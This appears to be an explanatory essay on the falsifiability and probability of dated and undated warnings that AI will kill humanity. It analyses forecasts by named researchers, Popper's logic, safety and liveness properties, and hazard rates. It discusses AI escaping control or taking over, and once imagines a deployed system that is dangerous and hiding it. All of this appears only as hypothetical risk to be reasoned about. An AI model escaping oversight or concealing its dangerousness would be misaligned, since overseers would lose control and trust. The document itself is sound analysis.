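# Open-ended time horizons and claims that dangerous AI will eventually arrive

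## Dated and undated warnings about AI

Many researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) may one day escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Some warnings give a date by which the disaster will or may happen, while others say only that it will happen eventually.

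Whether a warning includes a date affects what could count against it. The claim that a dangerous superintelligence will eventually exist would turn out true if a laboratory built one next year. If no laboratory had built one by 2050, or even by 2500, the claim would still not be false, because one could be built later. The claim that one will exist by 2050 would be false if none existed by then.

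### Terms

An existential claim is a claim that at least one thing or event of some kind exists or will occur. "There is a spare key in this house" and "a dangerous superintelligence will exist" are both existential claims. This sense of "existential" comes from logic and is unrelated to "existential risk", the usual name for threats to humanity's survival.

The horizon of a claim is the period it covers, and the last day of that period, if there is one, is the deadline. A forecast of rain this weekend has a two-day horizon and a deadline of Sunday, while "it will rain again" has an open-ended horizon and no deadline. A claim is dated if it has a deadline and undated if it doesn't.

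A claim is verifiable if some finite set of observations could establish it, and falsifiable if some finite set could contradict it. The claim that the key is in the house is both. Finding the key would verify it, and searching every room without finding the key would falsify it, because a house has a finite number of rooms. The courier's promise is also falsifiable, because a customer who has no parcel by Saturday morning knows that it was false. If the courier had promised only that the parcel would come, a delivery would still verify the promise, but no number of days without one would falsify it.

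### Warnings without a date

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) is a one-sentence recommendation that the world give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. It contains no date, number or forecast, so the passage of time cannot prove the signatories wrong.

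Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title alone states what would happen if someone built a superhuman AI, but not that anyone will. The claim that it will arrive is on the book's website, where a page headed *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* treats the technology as coming but declines to say when, on the ground that some things about the future are easy to predict but the timing is hard. According to the page, it might take another ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow.

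The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy leaves the horizon open in a different way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarises his case as comparing control of a superintelligence to perpetual motion, a problem that is effectively unsolvable "in the long run". Fifty years of successful control would not contradict that claim, because control could still fail later.

A warning about AI can give a probability without giving a deadline. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He mentions the next two to ten years, but as the period in which human actions will determine the outcome. His 50% would cover deaths in 2045 that resulted from a mistake made in 2030.

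In remarks that appear in Russian translation in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, Irving also explains that he settled some years ago on a range of 10% to 90%, felt unable to narrow it, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle. He does not expect his estimate to leave that range until humanity has either survived or not, so his time horizon ends with an event that has no date.

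### Warnings with a date

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Coxon gave a deadline, but only for what could happen, so even if everyone is alive in January 2031, it may still be true that AI could have killed them. He was also reporting what other people believe, which an honest poll of laboratory staff could check today.

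Less than ninety minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. Hubinger gave only a lower bound for the probability. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he was giving a personal view and later described the risk from present models as low.

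The next day, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told BBC Newsnight that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He confirmed the phrasing when asked, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. In October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance over ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), which took the figure from a recording of the event.

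Later readers can check these numbers against what happened, but the result won't be a simple yes or no. Hinton's 10% estimate implies that survival to 2036 is nine times as likely as extinction, so a decade without catastrophe would be little evidence against it. It would be stronger evidence against an estimate of 70%.

Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction within three years at about 70% unless governments regulate AI or the laboratories agree on a slowdown. According to El Balad's Arabic article *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, he stated the condition in a post saying that extinction within the next few years otherwise looks very likely. He gave the 70% figure in a reply under the post, where he also called regulation or a slowdown very possible. Aaj Tak's Hindi article *3 साल में खत्म हो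 सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* attaches the condition directly to the figure. Both articles translate his words, so the exact English wording is uncertain, but they agree on the substance.

If a government passes an effective law next year, Williams's 70% will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition will not have been met. The figure also differs from an overall estimate, which would include the risk under regulation. A reader who accepted the 70%, put the risk under regulation at 10%, and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 40%.

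The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports another conditional estimate, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% if nobody adds further safeguards. The percentage is the same as Hinton's, but "catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, moved from an undated warning to a dated one over the autumn. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which sets no end date. By November, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026),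 he was warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He said that one could give different horizons for different events, and that none of the numbers was based on a quantitative model or a comparable set of past cases. In an interview excerpted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he described the change himself, from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to a severe one within months.

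Retellings can easily drop or change a forecast's time horizon. Zeteo reported Hinton's 10% estimate without the decade it covered. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, opened with even odds over "the next year or so". Christiano had given those odds for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and had not tied them to a single year. His one-year figure, which Wilkins quotes later in the article, was "maybe 20 percent", for a broader event that includes enslavement and collateral damage as well as death.

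The table works out each deadline from the date of the statement.

| Speaker | Event | Chance given | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Dangerous AI arrives | No number | None | None stated |
| Irving | Everyone dies | About 50% | None | None stated |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of 2029 or 2030 | None stated |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | 10% | September 2036 | None stated |
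| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | September 2036 | None stated |
| Turner | AI kills everyone | One in three | October 2036 | "It depends on what we do next" |
| Williams | Human extinction | About 70% | September 2029 | No regulation or slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" | November 2029 | None stated |

Irving's 50% and Hinton's 10% can't be ranked until both cover the same period. Irving's statement, read as open-ended, gives a 50% chance that the event ever happens. The chance that it happens by 2036 can't be higher than that, but could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Hinton gives a 10% chance that it happens by 2036, so his chance that it ever happens could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The two men could therefore hold the same view, with a 10% chance of the event by 2036 and a 40% chance of it afterward. Hinton could also be the more pessimistic of the two.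 If the risk were 10% in every decade that humanity reached, the total risk would be about 47% after six decades and 52% after seven, and would keep rising.

### The complaint that nobody can test the warnings

The best-known version of the complaint came before the dated warnings of 2026. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the fear of extinction from AI "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He wrote that people usually answered that he could not prove it wouldn't happen.

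His second question has force against an undated warning, because no number of years without a catastrophe would contradict "eventually". His own thesis, "AI will not destroy the world", also covers all future time, but one catastrophe would falsify it and no number of safe years would verify it. It therefore passes the test he sets for his opponents, though few people might survive to see it falsified.

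Warnings with deadlines avoid part of this complaint but face another. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes a Washington Post editorial objecting that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) more harshly calls it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone. Both objections concern the grounds for a forecast, which a deadline does not supply. Hinton and Irving concede much of this point when they say how little basis they have for their numbers.

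There is some evidence that optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mainly about forecasts. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed over forecasts and over what causes what, but seldom over present facts. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but an undated warning leaves out a point they were arguing about.

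The reply to Andreessen is that the date is often unknowable. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions and wrote in 1939 to warn the United States about atomic weapons. He could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. His warning was sound without a date, and a government that waited for one would have acted too late. They add that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off.

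This reply works well against anyone who demands a day or a year, but less well against a request for a horizon. A life insurer doesn't know when a given customer will die but can still estimate the chance of death within ten years. Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and then discussed a figure for one decade. Someone who cannot name the year of arrival might still estimate how much of the danger falls before and after 2036, and others could then compare that estimate with Hinton's or Turner's. The reply also doesn't answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone, since signs of danger might be visible without a date.

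How does adding a deadline to a warning change which observations could prove it wrong? How does it change the warning's probability, both on the day someone gives it and after years in which nothing has happened? And does a government or laboratory that has to decide now need the date?

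## Why no observation can refute an undated claim

No number of years without a dangerous superintelligence can refute the claim that one will eventually exist, because one could still appear later. More generally, no failed search can refute a claim that something exists if the claim sets no limit on where or when to look.

### Popper on claims that something exists

Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) compared two forms of statement. "All ravens are black" is strictly universal, because it covers every raven at every place and time. "There are white ravens" is strictly existential, because it states that at least one white raven exists, with no limit on where or when. Denying a statement of one form produces a statement of the other. For example, if not all ravens are black, then there is a raven that is not black.

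Scientific laws are universal, so one can restate any of them as a denial that something exists. The law of conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", and a single working machine would refute it. By contrast, no observation could refute "there are white ravens". Even a million black ravens would not contradict it. Refuting it would require establishing that no raven has ever been white and that none ever will be, and nobody can search the whole world for all time.

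For the same reason, nobody can verify a law of nature by observation. Popper called statements of both forms "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each in only one direction. One white raven would verify the claim that white ravens exist, and one perpetual motion machine would refute the law that such machines are impossible.

The claim that a dangerous superintelligence will exist doesn't quite fit Popper's definition of a strictly existential statement, which has no limits in space or time. The claim covers only the present and future, and the people who make it usually mean a system that someone builds on Earth. These limits don't make it refutable, because it still sets no date by which the system must exist.

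### Limits that make a claim testable

In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, John Watkins gradually removed the limits from an existential claim. If there is a mermaid in a stretch of sea and an explorer can search all of it, the explorer is certain to find her. If the explorer can search only a random tenth of the sea, the chance falls to one in ten, and it keeps falling as the sea grows. Watkins concluded that once the sea has no boundary, the statement that a mermaid exists gives the explorer no reason to expect any observation.

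Watkins called existential statements with limits "circumscribed" and held that observation can refute them, at least in principle. In ordinary speech the limits are often unstated. A woman who cries out that there is a man in her room means that he is in that room now. Watkins remarked that a coastguard who telephoned headquarters to report only that ships in distress exist would be doing the job badly.

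Watkins's medical example is closer to the warnings about AI. A researcher looks for a cure for a disease and fails repeatedly. None of these failures contradicts the claim that a cure exists, but together they can refute the claim that three years of hard research will find one. On Watkins's account, a researcher who then gives up has tested the narrower claim and found it false, while one who never gives up, whatever happens, holds the wider claim as an article of faith. Watkins added that such stubbornness sometimes does more for science than giving up.

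A deadline limits a forecast about AI in the same way, but a time limit alone may not make the forecast testable. Banno (2020), in *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics*, an online discussion of Watkins's ideas, gives the example of someone who believes that the US military keeps a flying saucer at one of its bases. Investigators search every base they know of and find nothing, and the believer replies that this base is secret. Someone who had forecast a dangerous superintelligence by the end of 2035 could similarly say on 1 January 2036 that a laboratory has built one in secret, or that a system already in use is dangerous and hiding it. The forecaster also has to state beforehand what would count as a dangerous system and who would be able to tell whether one exists.

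A deadline makes a forecast falsifiable, but a determined defender can still dispute the evidence against it. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, conceded that no theory can be conclusively disproved, because someone can always say that the results are unreliable or that their conflict with the theory is only apparent. He therefore distinguished falsifiability, which depends on a theory's logical form, from falsification, which also requires people to accept the evidence against it.

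Some claims are even harder to test. Watkins called them "all-and-some" statements, because they have the form "for every thing of one sort, there is some thing of another". His main example was "every substance is soluble in some solvent". A lump of metal that fails to dissolve in everything chemists have tried doesn't refute this, because they may find a solvent for it tomorrow. Dissolving the metal wouldn't verify the statement either, since there would be other substances left to try. "Everybody has a soul-mate" is hard to test for the same reason, as it doesn't indicate how to find one. "Everybody has a mother" is easier to test, because a person's birth shows where to look.

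### Software that must eventually respond

Programmers face the same difficulty with software that is supposed to run indefinitely, such as the program that controls a lift. They want to guarantee that the doors never open between floors and that the lift eventually comes when someone presses the button. In a 1977 paper on proving programs correct, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport called the first kind of guarantee a safety property, which states that something will never happen, and the second a liveness property, which states that something will happen. In this technical sense of "safety", the thing that never happens need not be harmful.

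Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made liveness and safety mathematically precise in 1985. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. Let α stand for any finite beginning of a run and β for any infinite continuation of that beginning.

- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P. However the run has begun, it can still turn out to satisfy the property.
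- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β. Any run that violates the property does so by some definite moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

We can write history as a sequence with one entry per year, which is 0 if no dangerous superintelligence has yet existed and 1 if one has. "One will eventually exist" means that a 1 appears somewhere in the sequence. Even after a million zeros, the next entry could be a 1 and make the claim true, so it is a liveness property. "One will exist within ten years" is false once the first ten entries are zeros, whatever comes later, so it is a safety property.

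Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, someone might forecast that people will keep control of advanced AI until they shut it down, and that they will eventually shut it down. Losing control before any shutdown would refute the forecast, but no finite delay in shutting the AI down would. Someone who says the forecast has "held up so far" is therefore reporting only on the part about control.

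Engineers often rely on liveness properties, such as the guarantee that a lift will eventually come. No amount of watching the lift could refute that guarantee, so they check it by studying the program. If an engineer finds that the program can get stuck waiting for a signal that no other part of it will ever send, she has shown that the lift may never come. Similarly, a program with finitely many states that returns to exactly the same state, and keeps receiving the same inputs, will repeat the same loop forever. Knowledge of how a system works can therefore settle a question about "eventually" that observing its behaviour leaves open. Nobody has a description of how AI development will go that is complete enough to study in this way.

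### Being right without being sure

Formal learning theory studies mathematically which methods of inquiry are guaranteed to reach the truth. In separate 1965 papers, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam studied questions that a method can answer "in the limit". Such a method may change its answer as evidence comes in and must eventually settle on the right one, but there may be no way to tell when it has.

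Whether a dangerous superintelligence will ever exist is a question of this sort. Someone can answer "no" each year until one exists and "yes" from then on, changing the answer at most once. If one arrives in 2050, the answer is wrong until 2050 and right afterwards. If none ever arrives, the answer is always right.

A method that starts with "yes" can't match that, because it may have to change its answer twice. If nothing arrives, it must eventually switch to "no", or it would be wrong forever in a world where nothing ever arrives. If a dangerous superintelligence arrives after the switch, the method has to switch back.

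This slightly favours the sceptic's starting answer, but the "no" is never final. Someone using the method in 2500 would have no more proof that nothing was coming than someone using it today, whereas a forecast for 2035 is settled when 2035 ends. Counting changes of mind also ignores how long the answer was wrong. A government that answered "no" every year until a dangerous system existed would change its mind only once, but too late for the warning to be useful.

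### Five claims about dangerous AI

The table sorts five claims by whether a finite set of observations could prove or refute them. This sorting assumes that people already agree on what counts as a dangerous system and as a safeguard failure.

| Claim | Can observation verify it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI will come | Yes, with one dangerous system | No |
| Dangerous AI will come by the end of 2035 | Yes, with one dangerous system by then | Yes, if there is none by then |
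| No AI will ever be dangerous | No | Yes, with one dangerous system |
| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | Not by any human | Only if the claim says how soon |
| Every safeguard will eventually fail | No | No, while safeguards stay in use |

Andreessen's thesis is the sceptic's claim that dangerous AI will never arrive. No observation can confirm this claim, because it denies the pessimist's claim that dangerous AI will eventually arrive, which no observation can refute. A year without dangerous AI is logically consistent with both. But a sceptic doesn't have to say "never", and can argue that the pessimists have given too little reason to believe them without claiming anything about the year 2500.

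Yudkowsky and Soares's title claims that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Without a time limit, this is an all-and-some statement, meaning that for every superintelligence there is some later time by which everyone is dead. If people were still alive fifty years after the first superintelligence was built, a defender could say that the machine was waiting. With a limit of, say, ten years, the claim would be refuted if one person were still alive ten years after a superintelligence was built.

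If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, the claim would be true without anyone dying, because in elementary logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably also mean that building one would cause everyone's death, and a world in which nobody builds one would provide no direct test of that.

"Every safeguard will eventually fail" is the hardest of the five claims to test. A safeguard that has worked for thirty years may still fail in the thirty-first, and if it does, that doesn't confirm the claim, because other safeguards haven't failed yet. The one possible counterexample is a safeguard that a laboratory dismantles together with the AI system it controlled, since that safeguard would then never fail. A defender would probably answer that it would have failed if the laboratory had kept it running, which no one can now observe.

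Formal learning theory requires only that a method of inquiry eventually settle on the right answer, however long that takes and however many times its answer changes first. If there is no limit to how many safeguards people may build, no method is guaranteed to meet even this lenient standard for the claim that every safeguard will fail. Suppose an opponent who wants to defeat a given method can decide when each safeguard fails. The opponent keeps the current safeguard working until the method answers "no, not every safeguard will fail", then makes that safeguard fail and replaces it with a new one. If the method keeps returning to "no", every safeguard eventually fails, so the claim is true but the method never settles on "yes". If the method at some stage stops answering "no", the current safeguard works forever, so the claim is false but the method never settles on "no".

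### When nobody is left to check

The claim that dangerous AI will come is verifiable because a dangerous system might kill thousands of people and leave billions of witnesses. But no human could ever confirm the claim that AI will kill everyone, although a machine might keep a record. If that claim also has no deadline, no human could ever refute it either.

Adding a deadline to a prediction of human extinction lets people refute it but not confirm it. Anyone alive on 1 January 2036 will know that the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2035 was wrong, whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in two. Every extinction forecast that people can check after its deadline has failed, because a correct one would have left nobody to check it. Counting those failures is therefore different from counting a pollster's wrong calls, because people could also have observed the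 pollster's correct calls.

### Two ways to put an end to "eventually"

A defender of the undated claim could reply that the future may be finite. Astronomers expect the Sun to grow brighter until, in roughly a billion years, Earth can no longer support life like ours. If people never leave Earth, there will be a last day on which anyone could build a superintelligence, so the claim has a deadline even though it doesn't state one.

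The deadline exists, but nobody can use it to refute the claim. A hundred years is one ten-millionth of a billion years, so by the arithmetic of Watkins's mermaid example, a century without a dangerous superintelligence would rule out almost none of the time in which one could arrive. The example assumes that the mermaid is equally likely to be anywhere, whereas people who warn about AI don't think that arrival is equally likely in every century of the next billion years. But once they say how likely they think arrival is in different periods, they have added something that the word "eventually" leaves out. Hardly anyone would be able to record the result on the last day on which people could build anything. If a plague killed everyone next century, before anyone had built a superintelligence, the claim that people will build one would be false, but nobody would be left to notice.

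The philosopher David Chalmers set a much closer limit in his 2010 essay *The Singularity*. He argued that AI of at least human level will exist "before long", by which he meant within centuries. AI beyond human level, and then AI far beyond it, will each follow "soon after", by which he meant within decades. He qualified every step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. His conclusion leaves open whether the resulting systems would be dangerous.

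"Within centuries" does not name a year, so a critic would first have to get Chalmers to agree on one, such as 2510. If no human-level AI existed by then, that would count against his prediction only if no defeater, such as a nuclear war or a treaty banning the research, had got in the way. The exception is reasonable, because Chalmers was describing what people will do if nothing stops them. Williams's 70% estimate of extinction is similarly conditional, since it assumed no regulation and no slowdown.

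Lack of inclination is the doubtful item on the list. In 2510 a defender could say that people had never really wanted human-level AI, and the only evidence for this might be that they hadn't built it. Popper proposed that defenders of a theory may add an assumption to protect it only if the assumption makes the theory easier to test. Wars and treaties leave traces, so a defender who blamed one would be adding a claim that historians could check without relying on the absence of AI. A defender who blamed lack of interest would also need independent evidence, such as a long decline in research budgets. If Chalmers accepted that restriction, observation could refute his prediction, but not within the lifetime of today's readers.

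### What "unfalsifiable" does not mean

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. Before 1938, biologists thought that the coelacanth, a large fish known from fossils, had died out tens of millions of years ago. If someone had claimed that living coelacanths existed somewhere, at some time, no number of failed searches would have disproved it. Then a fishing crew caught one off South Africa. Watkins used this example to argue that the catch showed the claim was true without changing its logical form, so whether the claim is falsifiable can't depend on whether anyone has found the fish.

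An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful. The logical positivists, philosophers active in Vienna when Popper was young, held that a factual statement has meaning only if observation could in principle verify it. An undated warning about AI passes that test. Popper rejected the test, partly because it counts statements such as "unicorns exist" as scientific, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He proposed falsifiability as a way to separate science from everything else, and called it a "legend" that he had meant it as a test of meaning. He called strictly existential statements "metaphysical", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he thought unscientific theories could be enlightening, and that even myths had helped people to understand the world.

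Watkins reached the same conclusion by arguing that anyone who can understand a statement can also understand its denial. Andreessen's "AI will not destroy the world" is plainly meaningful, and its denial is the pessimists' undated claim. That claim is therefore meaningful too, although nothing could falsify it. By Popper's standard, its only failing is that, taken alone, it is not scientific. But Popper allowed that an existential claim can add to the testable content of a wider theory, such as one that specifies where to look.

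Some philosophers think Popper's standard is the wrong one. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that good science differs from bad in the strength of its evidence, and that falsifiability is a poor substitute because bad theories can easily be falsifiable. Nineteenth-century believers in a flat Earth drew maps that put the southern tips of Africa and South America much too far apart, so sailors could test the theory. Dowsers, who say they can find underground water with a stick, make predictions precise enough that a German ministry paid for a test of 500 dowsers in 1986. A forecast can also be easy to falsify and still not be worth believing, such as "A dangerous superintelligence will exist by next Tuesday."

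Norton also gives a case in which scientists reasonably reject a claim that no observation could refute. The claim is that an undiscovered element belongs between nitrogen and oxygen, which are neighbours in the periodic table. To rule it out by searching, chemists would have to look everywhere and for all time, but they reject it because well-supported theories of the atom leave no room for such an element. The claim that someone will eventually build a perpetual motion machine is closer to the warnings about AI, since it too predicts an invention and gives no date. Physicists reject it because it conflicts with the conservation of energy, not because inventors have failed so far.

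Popper would agree that the law and the prediction contradict each other, since he held that only a universal statement can contradict a strictly existential one. But he denied that any number of successful tests could make a law even probable. Norton thinks that the evidence for energy conservation is very strong, and that it therefore counts just as strongly against the prediction of a perpetual motion machine. Norton seems to be right, at least about what physicists do. They reject such machines without examining each one, which would be hard to justify if the evidence didn't support the law.

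If Norton is right, a well-supported theory that no machine could greatly exceed human ability, or that people could always keep control of one that did, would be good evidence against the undated warning today. No such theory currently has anything like the standing of energy conservation. Pessimists have no theory of that standing either, so both sides have to argue from weaker evidence.

Norton takes another objection from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who noticed that a falsifiable statement can have unfalsifiable consequences. "Dangerous AI will come by 2035" implies "dangerous AI will come", so anyone who believes the first must believe the second, yet only the first is scientific by Popper's standard. Watkins had already accepted this and did not think it a problem, because a consequence can contain much less information than the statement that implies it. That is a fair reply about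 logic, and it also applies to missed deadlines. If 2035 ends with no dangerous AI, the dated claim is refuted but the undated claim it implied is not.

Despite his criticism, Norton thinks that unfalsifiability is worth noticing as a symptom. Sometimes it shows that a claim has so little connection with experience that no evidence could bear on it, as with claims about universes that never interact with our own. Sometimes it shows that a claim has failed and its defenders have reworded it. Someone who forecasts dangerous AI by 2035 and then, in 2036, says only that it is still coming would be rewording a failed claim. Declining to give a date does not by itself mean that Yudkowsky and Soares are doing this, and a critic would do better to ask what evidence they have that dangerous AI is coming at all.

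## How deadlines and years without arrival change the probability

Nobody has built a dangerous superintelligence so far. This can't refute the claim that somebody eventually will, but it can make the claim less probable. How much less depends on when the person making the claim expected it to happen, which the word "eventually" doesn't specify.

### The chance by a date and the chance of ever

Let F(t) be the probability that a dangerous superintelligence arrives within the next t years, and let q be the probability that one ever arrives. F(t) never falls as t grows, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. It also never exceeds q, because q includes arrival at any time.

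Whatever the evidence, "dangerous AI will come" is at least as probable as "dangerous AI will come by the end of 2035", because the first claim is true whenever the second is. Dropping the date makes a forecast safer by making it less specific.

The hazard rate is the probability of arrival in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. It is easy to confuse with the probability, as seen from today, that arrival will fall in a particular later year. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, contains a forecast that shows the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had estimated when an AI system will match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though such a system need not be dangerous. Ord's breakdown of the estimate by US presidential term gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the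 one after that and 24% to all later terms.

If the current term ends without such a system, 72 of the 100 percentage points remain, and 35 of them belong to the next term. The hazard for that term is therefore 35/72, or 49%. If that term also passes without arrival, the hazard for the third is 13/37, or 35%. That is higher than the 28% Kokotajlo now gives the current term, even though he now gives the third term only 13%.

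Getting through n years without arrival means getting through each of them in turn. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on, then

1 − F(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

### When "eventually" becomes nearly certain

Suppose the hazard rate is 1% every year. The chance of getting through ten years without arrival is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 9.6%. Within a hundred years it is 63%, and within a thousand it is 99.996%. Two people who share this forecast can therefore disagree about whether arrival is unlikely or inevitable because one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the next millennium.

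With a constant hazard, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is always 9.6%, however many years have already passed without it. Someone who was sure of that hazard could say "about 10% within ten years" in 2026, 2036 and 2046 without contradicting herself.

The near-certainty disappears if the hazard falls fast enough. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives is only about 25%, with nearly all of that chance in the first century. If the hazard falls slowly, eventual arrival can still be certain. For example, if it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the chance of no arrival in n years is 99/(99 + n), which approaches zero as n grows.

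| Hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, 1 in 102 and so on | 9.2% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% at first, falling smoothly by half every 20 years | 8% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

Whether dangerous AI is certain to arrive eventually depends on the sum of the hazard rates for all future years. If the sum grows without limit, the probability that it never arrives is zero. If the sum levels off and no single year's hazard is 100%, there is some chance that it never arrives. For example, the sum 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + … grows without limit, though very slowly, while hazards that start at 1/100 and halve every 20 years add up to about 0.29.

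The argument that a dangerous superintelligence must come "given enough time" therefore assumes that the hazard rate doesn't fall too fast. Persistence doesn't guarantee success either. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to invest in, when at most one of them can succeed. They prove that if the search is worth starting, the researcher should never stop before finding the innovation, but has a positive probability of never finding it. Laboratories might likewise pursue superintelligence for as long as they exist and never build it.

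The hazard for advanced AI might fall. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would come "this decade or bust". He attributed the past decade's progress to the computing power used to train the leading systems, which had grown more than fourfold a year. He argued that this growth can't continue beyond 2030 because chips, electricity and the share of the economy that can go into training are all limited. Later progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have made the easier discoveries.

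Patel immediately qualified "bust", saying he meant a lower probability per year. He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", which means the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Under a lognormal distribution, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, eventually falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the total probability of arrival is still 100%. Taken literally, Patel's curve allows for a very long wait but assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving.

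Even if dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year, it may never arrive if something else can end AI development first. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of arrival and a 0.5% chance of an event that stops AI research for good, such as a plague that kills everyone. Arrival is then twice as likely as the other event to happen first, so the probability that it ever arrives is two-thirds. If the annual chance of the other event were 0.1%, that probability would be 91%.

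### A letter that may not be in the desk

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there, and a search through a desk shows how strong that evidence is. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for an important letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. After four drawers are found empty, how likely is the letter to be in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

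The easiest way to solve this is to picture two extra, locked drawers that stand for "somewhere else", so that the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six remain, four of them in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.80 to 4/6, or 0.67, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 1/6, or 0.17. After seven empty drawers, only one desk drawer and the two locked ones remain, so both chances are 1/3.

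The same thing happens when people wait for an event. Falk and her coauthors describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between ten and eleven one morning. The geneticist was anaesthetising bottles of flies to examine them, and if he were interrupted, the flies would wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, yet he was more nervous about starting another bottle. Both reactions were correct, and someone might likewise reasonably become less convinced with each decade that a dangerous superintelligence will ever come, but more worried about the decade ahead.

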